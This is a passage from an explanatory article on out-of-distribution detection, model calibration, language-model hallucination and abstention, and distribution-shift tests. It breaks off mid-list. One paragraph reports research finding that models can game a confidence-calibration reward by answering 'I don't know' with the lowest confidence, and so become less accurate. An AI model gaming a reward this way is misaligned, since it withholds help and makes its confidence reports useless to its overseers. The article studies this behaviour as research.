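When the input to the last layer grows tenfold, m grows tenfold and v a hundredfold. The square root therefore grows about as fast as m, and the ratio levels off. In the earlier example, where m is 1 for the original input, suppose that v is also 1:

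| Scale of the input | Ordinary confidence | Confidence with a Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |
| Without limit | 1 | 0.83 |

Engineers can add this correction to a trained network without retraining it. But the cap on confidence depends on the variance and may still be high. With a variance of 0.25 in the same example, confidence would rise to 0.96. A larger variance lowers the cap but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues proved the result only for two classes, though their experiments suggest that it holds for more.

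The correction doesn't change the answer either: an input that the ordinary network classifies as a cat is still classified as a cat, but with less confidence. The correction also depends on the output of the earlier layers. If those layers turn an aeroplane into nearly the same numbers as a dog, the last layer can't detect that the picture was unusual. Methods that score unfamiliarity directly are meant to address this problem.

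Accuracy may decline more gradually than these extreme cases suggest. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that neural networks' performance declines gradually as inputs move away from the training distribution, sometimes at a rate comparable to humans'. If confidence doesn't fall at the same rate, a gradual decline may be harder to notice than a sudden one.

### Language models and "I don't know"

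A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses softmax to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then selects one, so it always produces something. Unlike the cat-and-dog classifier, it can express doubt by writing "I don't know", but language models still often produce plausible falsehoods, known as *hallucinations*.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute this confidence partly to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and partly to how developers score models afterwards.

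The argument about pretraining starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. An estimate due to Alan Turing then implies that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday does not appear in the training text. A model that imitates the text well will give dates for these people about as often as the text would, and almost all of the dates will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this for a setting with no questions and no option of saying "I don't know".

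The 2025 version derives it from a more general result. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and use the model to sort them by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output is at least

2 × (its error rate on this test) − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

A birthday question has 364 possible errors and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, its error rate on the test is close to one half, and nearly everything it writes about those birthdays will be false.

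The 20% figure is an approximation that is close only when there is a lot of training data. For facts of this kind, with δ at zero, the exact formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million.

None of this requires a distribution shift. The questions come from the same source as the training text, and that text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues treat out-of-distribution questions as a separate cause. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which people rarely ask in that form and which may lead some models to answer "lead". So a confident falsehood is not good evidence that a question was unfamiliar in the sense used here.

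OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce falsehoods. But most tests that compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same observation about four widely used tests. Two of them are multiple-choice tests on which a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

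One proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining earns 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it would score better by declining.

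In a reply to *Why language models hallucinate*, russabbott objects that the argument confuses fluent language with valid statements. Pretraining does reward likely text rather than true text, but the theorem shows that errors arise even when all the training text is true. The argument about scoring is less secure. It establishes what the tests reward, and developers plausibly respond to those rewards, but a proof about expected scores cannot show how much of any particular model's hallucination comes from the tests.

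### Tests with stated penalties

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their argument. They added a simple safeguard, having the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. With this safeguard, the share of questions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly fell from 71% to 61%, but the share it answered wrongly fell from about 28% to 9%. A ranking by accuracy would rate the model as worse with the safeguard. The other three models showed the same pattern.

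When the prompts stated the scoring rule, all four models declined to answer more often as the penalties rose, but still not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models may not abstain more often when the stakes are higher. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have increased the share further, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points.

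This was not simply because they misjudged their own chances. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a given answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, they averaged 0.04, while a gradual response to the threshold would have scored about 0.22. These results come from one researcher's preprint, and the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond. But Moon's results are a reason to be careful with experiments that count only how often a model declines. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, answered all 100 questions for which it had no evidence, and declined all 100 when instructed to abstain. The test included only questions that the model should have declined, so it could not show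 whether the instruction would also have made the model decline questions it could answer.

Moon also tried making the decision outside the model. The model estimated the chance that its answer was right, a separate step corrected this estimate using questions with known answers, and a fixed rule withheld the answer if the corrected estimate was too low. This did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when the correction was fitted to the test questions themselves. It did worse than the line at a threshold of 75% when the correction was fitted to one collection of trivia questions and applied to another. The correction also assumed a certain distribution of questions, and it gave no signal when the questions changed.

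Training on the right rewards might do better. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that a model trained with stated confidence targets needed no outside rule of this kind and largely kept its general abilities. But a badly chosen reward can encourage a model not to answer. If a model earns points when its stated confidence matches its result, it can earn them by giving an answer that is certain to count as wrong, such as "I don't know", and reporting the lowest possible confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that under some rewards of this type, models declined to answer more often and became less accurate.

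### Failures in use

Systems in everyday use fail in similar ways, although the cause is harder to establish than in an experiment. In 2021, Language Log's *Knowing when you don't know* described a test in which the English speech recognizers of Google, Amazon and IBM were given a French sentence about work and broken lives. Google's returned "Recovering a pavoni to sell Breezy Novi Community, Catalyst of Celeste", and the other two returned similar nonsense. The input was clearly out of distribution, and the failure was noticed only because the tester knew what the sentence meant. However, the test used only one sentence, and the tester had told the systems that it was English. One reader commented that many speech recognizers report a confidence for each word, but the blog's author replied that these figures had never been very good in his experience.

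A better-documented case is a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software manages patient records for many American hospitals, supplied the model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the data Epic used to build it. They compared the model's scores with what later happened in 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The AUROC for separating stays with sepsis from the rest was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

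The software raised no error during the ten months the researchers studied. They found the fault by working out which patients had really developed sepsis, but it is less clear that distribution shift caused it. Michigan's patients and routines may have differed from those in Epic's data, but the researchers also defined sepsis by clinical criteria, while Epic had relied on billing codes. The model also used doctors' orders as inputs, so some of its apparent success may have come from cases that doctors had already recognized. To isolate the effect of shift, someone would have to apply one definition at both Michigan and the hospitals where Epic built the model. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 it released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own data first.

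The pandemic offers stronger evidence of shift in the same model. Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in early 2020 and found that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, which left a sicker group of patients, and COVID-19 causes fever and rapid breathing, as sepsis does. Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off that April. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can lead to sepsis. A count of alerts doesn't show how many were correct.

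In a more recent example, on November 11, 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, including a closed-end investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The researchers chose the question as an illustration, so the result doesn't show how often chatbots make such errors. It also doesn't show that the question was unlike the training data, because the abbreviation may have been missing from that data or may have appeared too rarely for the models to learn it. A user sees the same confident answer in either case, and only someone with access to the training data could find out which it was.

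## Can a model tell that a single input is unfamiliar?

An out-of-distribution detector can often recognize an input that is very different from the training data, but it is much less reliable when the input differs in a way the model never had to learn. Most detectors score an input using the classifier's outputs, the values in its inner layers, or a separate model of how common the input is.

### Confidence and energy

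The simplest detector reuses the confidence that a classifier already reports. *Maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest of the softmax shares:

MSP(x) = max over k of e^(f_k(x)) / (e^(f_1(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x)))

Here f_k(x) is the classifier's score for class k, and the detector flags an input if its MSP is low. Like any softmax share, MSP depends only on the differences between scores, so it is the same for scores of 2 and 1 as for −8 and −9.

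Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. In its simplest form, the *energy* of an input is

E(x) = −log(e^(f_1(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x)))

and a higher energy means a less familiar input. Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.31, while −8 and −9 give 7.69, so the detector can now tell the two pictures apart. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs had a confidence of 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

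Across six collections of unfamiliar images, replacing MSP with energy reduced the average FPR@95 (here, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones) from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two collections. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

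The usual training loss does not determine an input's energy. Adding 10 to both of an input's scores lowers its energy by 10 but leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that energy reflects how common an input is because training lowers the energy of the training examples. Extreme inputs can also look too familiar. If making a picture ten times brighter changes its scores from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10, its energy falls to about −20, so the detector rates it as more familiar than the original.

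*TriScore* (2026) identifies a related problem: some classes generally get higher scores than others, even when the evidence for a particular input is no stronger. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average score on familiar data before calculating the energy.

### Distance from the training examples

Before a neural network calculates its scores, it converts the input into a list of numbers called *features*. Training examples of the same class tend to form a cluster in these features. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a new input is from the nearest cluster, allowing for the cluster's shape:

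D²(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

In this formula, z is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Suppose there are only two features, with the average cat at (0, 0) and the average dog at (6, 6). Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For an input that differs from a class average by a in one feature and b in the other, the squared distance is (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

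| Features of the new input | Straight-line distance to the average cat | D² to cats | D² to dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.4 | 17.8 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 40 | 80 |

Both inputs are the same straight-line distance from the average cat. But cats with a high value for one feature usually have a high value for the other, so (2, 2) is fairly ordinary and (2, −2) is unusual. If the features follow a bell curve, about 95% of cats have a D² below 6. A detector with a threshold of 6 accepts (2, 2) and flags (2, −2).

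Real clusters may not be bell-shaped. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists alternatives, including the distance to the k-th nearest training example, which does not assume the clusters have any particular shape.

### The likelihood of an input

A *generative model* estimates p(x), the density of familiar inputs around x, and a detector can flag any input for which p(x) is low. This approach seems the most direct because it doesn't depend on what a classifier learned. Li and colleagues, whose 2025 critique covers all three kinds of detector, use a simple example to show that p(x) is not enough to tell whether an input is unfamiliar.

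Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow N(2, 1). The familiar density is 0.054 at both x = 2 and x = −2, so a detector based on this density alone gives the two inputs the same score. The unfamiliar density is 0.399 at 2 but 0.00013 at −2. If both kinds of input are equally common, an input of 2 has an 88% chance of being unfamiliar, and an input of −2 has a 0.2% chance.

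The chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio of the two densities, which in this example is

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) = e^(2x − 2)

The ratio rises with x, so the best detector flags only high values of x. If it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, its threshold is 1.64 and it catches 64% of unfamiliar ones. At the same acceptance rate, a detector that uses p(x) has to flag values below −1.96 and above 1.96, and it catches 52%. The AUROC is 0.92 for the best detector and 0.86 for the one that uses p(x).

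A less accurate model of the familiar data can even be a better detector. If the generative model wrongly puts the mean at −1 instead of 0, it rates high values as less likely than low ones, and the AUROC rises from 0.86 to nearly 0.92. Li and colleagues likewise found that making a model of real ImageNet features fit the familiar data less well improved its detection of unfamiliar images.

p(x) can still be useful. If unfamiliar inputs were equally likely to come from N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1), flagging inputs at both ends would be the best policy. A detector based on p(x) in effect assumes something about unfamiliar inputs, even if its designers never stated the assumption.

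The result also depends on the scale used to record the input. Suppose the density of applicants' incomes is 0.00001 per dollar at $20,000 and 0.000002 per dollar at $200,000, so the higher income looks less familiar. If the lender records the natural logarithm of income instead, each density is multiplied by the income, giving 0.2 and 0.4, and the lower income looks less familiar. The ratio of two distributions' densities at the same income would be the same on either scale.

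A further problem is that image models may learn details that many kinds of picture share. Li and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Although the model had not been trained on photographs of textures, it often restored noisy ones accurately, so its restoration error gave little sign that they were unfamiliar.

### Evidence that a classifier never learned

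The critique applies mainly to detectors that rely on a classifier. If training didn't require the cat-and-dog classifier to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane, the aeroplane's features may match a dog's. Both images then get the same Mahalanobis distance and the same energy, so neither score can separate them.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new pictures of these kinds correctly. They then gave it pictures of dogs, whose features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, even though a person could tell cats and dogs apart at once.

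Detectors based on confidence have a second weakness, because a model can be uncertain about a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, each of which could be the right answer. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 for separating these photographs from images of new classes. A model can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. For example, an ImageNet classifier was often highly confident about pictures of stripes, which belong to none of its classes.

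They also measured how often such errors occur. They tested 14 models, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as the familiar data. The unfamiliar images came from three collections: textures, nature photographs, and ImageNet-OOD, which draws on a larger version of ImageNet but excludes classes that overlap with the 1,000. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for energy and two similar scores, so these detectors missed most of the unfamiliar images.

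A better formula can help only if the features contain the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. To estimate how much of it they contain, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of image, although an ordinary detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. They treated one minus this classifier's AUROC as the error that no feature-based method could remove. For ImageNet-OOD, this error was over 5% even for the largest model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

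The 5% figure is a useful estimate, but not a strict limit. A linear classifier can separate two groups only with a flat boundary, and a curved boundary might separate them better. However, using examples of the unfamiliar images makes the estimate more favorable to the detector.

In practice, detectors did considerably worse than this, partly because most features are irrelevant to any given difference. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only a small set of directions chosen using the unfamiliar images. But directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and nature photographs, so engineers can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what kind of unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

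Combining features with confidence helped in some cases but not in others. LLNL, an American government laboratory, reports more consistent gains from PAGER, a method its researchers helped develop for models that predict numbers instead of classes. PAGER combines an estimate of uncertainty with a measure of how well an input fits the training data, because low uncertainty does not always mean low risk. Its success on benchmarks for predicting numbers may not carry over to images.

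Bayesian methods do not supply the missing information either. The last-layer method that Kristiadi and colleagues used to reduce overconfidence depends on disagreement among plausible sets of weights. More training data leaves fewer sets plausible, so the disagreement shrinks. Li and colleagues found that as they added familiar training examples, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

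### Training on unfamiliar examples

If the problem is that training includes nothing unfamiliar, an obvious remedy is to include some. In *outlier exposure*, engineers add a collection of other images and train the model to divide its confidence equally among the known classes when it sees them. The loss is

L = (average loss on familiar examples) + α × (average loss on outliers, with equal shares as the right answer)

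where α sets how much the outliers count. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the target for an aeroplane would be 0.5 for each class.

This can work very well on benchmarks. Liu and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 classifier whose average FPR@95 was 51% with MSP. Outlier exposure reduced this to 8.5%, and their own version, which trains the model to give outliers high energy, reduced it to 3.3%. They report that accuracy on familiar images stayed about the same.

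*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution to energy training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar training images from the outliers used in training. This helps explain both the success of energy training and its limits, because such a classifier may also recognize other images as unfamiliar, but only if they differ from the familiar ones in ways similar to those outliers.

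In Li and colleagues' test, outlier exposure improved detection for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images under covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy pictures of the known classes. The training had made the model's predictions less confident on many unusual pictures, including some it could otherwise have classified.

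The loss of accuracy matters because engineers often want a model to work despite a change instead of flagging it. A car's vision software, for example, should still recognize a pedestrian in fog. Designers build networks to give the same output when an object moves within the picture, so it would be odd to rely on that output to detect the movement.

Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

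### What familiar examples alone can teach

These failures might be faults of particular detectors, or they might arise because detectors learn only from familiar examples. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of familiar examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, without being told how common unfamiliar inputs will be.

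If every pair of distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable. The proof uses pairs that overlap, such as N(0, 1) and N(2, 1). For learning to be possible, the lowest error on any mixture must satisfy

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

where α is now the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. Accepting everything gives no errors on familiar inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But on an even mixture of N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), even the best detector is wrong 16% of the time.

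The best threshold depends on α. It is x = 1 if half of all inputs are unfamiliar and about 2.1 if a tenth are. Familiar examples contain no information about α, however many there are. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that detection can be learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, if the learner is given α in advance.

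Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail even without the overlap. Suppose the lender has seen incomes of $40,000 and $41,000. Without further assumptions, it cannot tell whether an income of $40,500 is familiar but has not occurred yet, or belongs to a group it has never served. Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail in this situation when the detectors under consideration have limited complexity but can accept infinitely many inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the result to detectors of any complexity and to learners that may use more examples for harder distributions.

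Detection becomes learnable under stronger conditions:

- **A finite set of inputs.** If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and only finitely many inputs are possible, a large enough network can learn to separate them, because the training data will eventually include nearly everything familiar.
- **A finite set of familiar distributions.** For each one, a single detector must come close to the lowest error on the familiar inputs and on every allowed kind of unfamiliar input at once. Fang and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when the inputs are bounded.
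- **A gap.** If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one, a detector can safely accept anything within τ of a training example. Its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate.
- **Smooth densities.** Garov and Chaudhuri show that a gap is unnecessary if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the density of either kind changes gradually enough.

Detecting a gap in the training data may still require an impractical amount of data. If a loan application has four fields with ten ranges each, there are 10,000 combinations to cover. With 100 such fields, there are 10¹⁰⁰. Real data usually occupy only a small part of such a space, which may be why distance-based detectors work at all.

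*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of Fang and colleagues' paper, reaches similar conclusions when the goal is to maximize AUROC instead of minimizing error. The problem therefore remains even without a threshold. The paper recommends designing different detectors for different situations instead of expecting one to work everywhere.

### A learner that abstains when its hypotheses disagree

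An older result is more positive because it replaces the question of whether an input is unfamiliar with whether the evidence so far determines the right answer. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a learner that starts with a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each input, it compares the answers of all the hypotheses it has not yet ruled out:

1. If they agree, it gives their answer.
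2. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer, and discards every hypothesis that was wrong.

Each time the learner says "I don't know", it rules out at least one hypothesis, because two that disagree can't both be right. The true hypothesis is never ruled out, so the learner never gives a wrong answer and abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

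In one example, a fight breaks out in a bar if one customer, the instigator, is present and another, the peacemaker, is not. With three customers, Ann, Bob and Carl, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner can abstain at most five times.

Suppose Ann and Bob come in on the first evening. Two of the six hypotheses predict a fight and four do not, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, which means that Carl is the peacemaker and either Ann or Bob is the instigator. The next evening, all three come in. The learner has never seen this group before, but both remaining hypotheses predict no fight, so it answers correctly. On the third evening, Ann comes in alone. The two hypotheses disagree, so the learner abstains again. No fight breaks out, so Bob must be the instigator, and the learner can now predict every evening correctly after abstaining only twice.

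An out-of-distribution detector might have flagged the second evening because the group was new. The learner did not need to flag it, because its hypotheses connected the new group to earlier evidence. Its guarantee also holds for inputs in any order and with any frequencies, even if an opponent chooses them, so covariate shift cannot make it wrong.

The assumption that one of the hypotheses is true is much harder to satisfy. Suppose Bob starts fights only on Fridays, and the first evening was a Friday. The learner could reach the same conclusion as before and then predict a fight every time Bob came in without Carl. It would fail silently and never detect the mistake, because it receives correct answers only when it abstains, and it never abstains once only one hypothesis is left. The 2008 paper leaves the case where no hypothesis in H is true as an open problem.

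The basic method also requires answers without noise, although the paper gives versions that tolerate some. The learner may also have to abstain very often. For example, a simple rule might require several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. With 40 possible conditions, a learner that guesses and corrects itself makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong could have to abstain on the order of a million times. A neural network has far more possible settings than there are rules of this kind, and engineers have no guarantee that any setting is exactly right.

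This result is consistent with Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems because the learner has two advantages that a detector trained only on familiar inputs lacks. It starts with a list of possibilities that includes the correct one, and someone supplies the answer whenever it abstains.

### The case for detectors

Defenders of OOD detectors can reply that a detector can be useful without working in every situation. MSP and energy require no retraining and take almost no extra computation. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do better in practice than in theory because real data and the benchmarks have favorable properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, Fang and colleagues note that their theory supports detection when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style.

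This is a reasonable defense if the lender mainly wants to catch photographs of receipts in a system meant for passports. It is weaker at catching a slightly different passport, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether detection is possible in such cases.

Results from larger models trained on more varied data strengthen the defenders' case. In Li and colleagues' tests with ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 for energy was 78% with ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet alone, and 47% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, so the detector still accepted nearly half of the unfamiliar images with the larger model. On textures, the rate fell from 59% to 39%. A model that has learned to represent many kinds of object is more likely to have features that separate an aeroplane from a dog. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally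 helps, but argue that it does not correct the mismatch between what detectors measure and what engineers want to know.

Some of the improvement may come from earlier training on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection of ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for some models that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, so these models had already been trained on images of those classes before engineers adapted the models to the 1,000 familiar ones.

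### Unfamiliar questions and language models

The same uncertainty affects language models, whose developers often do not disclose the training text. A direct test is possible with a smaller model whose task and training data are known. Li and colleagues used a version of BART, a language model that predates today's chatbots, trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model was 96% accurate on new examples from the collection used to train it for this task.

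They then tried sentence pairs based on image captions. All four confidence-based scores had an FPR@95 between 95% and 96%, which is no better than chance, since a random score would also accept 95% of the unfamiliar pairs. The scores also missed most of the unfamiliar pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, with an FPR@95 of 83% to 88% according to the appendix, though the main text gives a figure above 92%.

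These results do not show how often BART was wrong. The caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so BART may have classified many of them correctly. The results also come from one older model with a fixed list of answers, and a modern chatbot might do better.

The 2026 tests by Kalai and colleagues provide more recent but less direct evidence. Gemini 3 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers when it declined every question on which its two attempts disagreed, so its answers evidently contained some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong. But disagreement is a sign of possible error, not unfamiliarity. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, and its attempts may differ on a familiar question that has several good answers. In Moon's experiments, small models largely ignored the confidence threshold they were given,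 which suggests that having this information and acting on it are separate abilities.

When the training set is vast, an input could be "unfamiliar" in several ways. The exact question may be absent from the training text, which is true of many questions that a model answers well. The fact it asks for may be absent, or may appear too rarely for the model to learn it. Or the question may require an unusual combination of common facts. A detector could do well on one of these kinds of unfamiliarity and badly on another. An outside tester often can't tell which kind applies, as with "PGGB".

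Companies that use such models can instead define the expected distribution themselves. Li and colleagues observe that the user ultimately chooses what counts as out of distribution. Suppose the lender runs a chatbot to answer questions about its loans. The lender can collect several thousand ordinary customer questions, convert each to features with a model it can inspect, and flag any new question whose features are far from all of theirs. A question about Portuguese inheritance tax would then count as unfamiliar even if the chatbot's training text covered the subject thoroughly. The lender would still have to check whether the chatbot's answer was right.

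## How many inputs does it take to detect that the distribution has changed?

Evidence too weak to flag one input can add up over a batch. The number of inputs needed ranges from about twenty to many thousands, depending on the size of the change, the number of features, and how many false alarms people will tolerate.

### Comparing two samples

A *two-sample test* compares a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones. Its *p-value* is the chance that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as these do. The lender compares the p-value with the significance level.

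The lender could check the share of applicants under 25 only because someone already suspected that age group. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test* checks every possible cut-off in a numerical feature. At each cut-off z, it compares the share of old inputs at or below z with the share of new inputs at or below z, and it keeps the largest gap:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose five past applicants were 24, 31, 38, 45 and 59 years old, and today's five are 19, 21, 22, 23 and 40. At a cut-off of 23, the share of applicants who are 23 or younger is 0% in the past group and 80% in today's. No other cut-off gives a larger gap, so D = 0.8.

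If both groups came from the same distribution, all 252 ways of dividing these ten ages into two groups of five would be equally likely. Twenty of them give a D of at least 0.8, so the p-value is 7.9%. At the 5% level, the test does not detect a change, even though four of today's five applicants are younger than every past applicant. With ten people in each group and the same D, the p-value would be 0.2%.

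If the lender has a very large set of old records and m new applicants, the test reports a change at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36/√m. A rise in the share of under-25s from 10% to 40% creates a gap of 0.3, which exceeds this limit at about 20 applicants. A rise from 10% to 13% creates a gap of 0.03, which takes about 2,000. A change one tenth as large therefore needs a hundred times as many inputs. (At exactly these numbers the test would still often miss the change, because the observed gap varies by chance.)

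### Testing many features

If the lender runs a separate test at the 5% level on each of 20 independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a feature raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent.

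With the correction, the number of inputs the KS test needs to reach the limit grows much more slowly than the number of features. It rises by a factor of about 1.8 for 20 features and about 2.8 for 784.

However, testing each feature separately cannot detect a change in how features combine. Suppose half of the past applicants were older people with high incomes and half were young people with low incomes. Now half are young people with high incomes and half are older people with low incomes. The distributions of age and income are each the same as before, so separate KS tests would not detect the change, however many applicants there were.

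*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect it because it compares whole inputs. It starts from a measure of similarity between two inputs x and x′, such as e^(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them and σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Then

MMD² = (average similarity among old inputs) + (average similarity among new inputs) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new inputs)

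With this measure of similarity, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, let +1 stand for a high age or income and −1 for a low one, and let σ be 4. The average similarity is 0.57 within each group and 0.37 between the groups, so MMD² is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40.

Even samples from the same distribution differ a little, so the test also needs a p-value. To compute it, the test pools all the inputs, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as the original one.

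### Why extra dimensions make changes harder to detect

MMD becomes less able to detect a change as the number of features grows. Suppose there are d independent features, each with a variance of 1, and the average of one of them rises by 1. The squared distance between an old and a new input then rises by 1 on average, whatever d is. But the squared distance between two inputs also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(8d), which is 2.8 for one feature, 28 for 100 and 283 for 10,000.

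The unchanged features add noise that makes the change harder to detect. For a test that compares distances, the number of inputs needed to detect this change grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, so 100 times as many features require about ten times as many inputs.

Separate tests work better here because noise in one feature does not affect the test on another. They do worse when a change affects many features slightly. If each of 100 features shifts by 0.1, the averages of the old and new inputs are as far apart as before, but no single feature differs much.

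People often reduce the problem by converting each input into a few numbers before testing. This can also discard evidence of a change, since two different distributions of inputs may produce the same distribution of those numbers.

### The *Failing Loudly* experiments

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such combinations of summary and test, and later studies still use the work as a reference. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. After training their models on ordinary images, they altered a separate set of images in several ways:

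- They added random noise.
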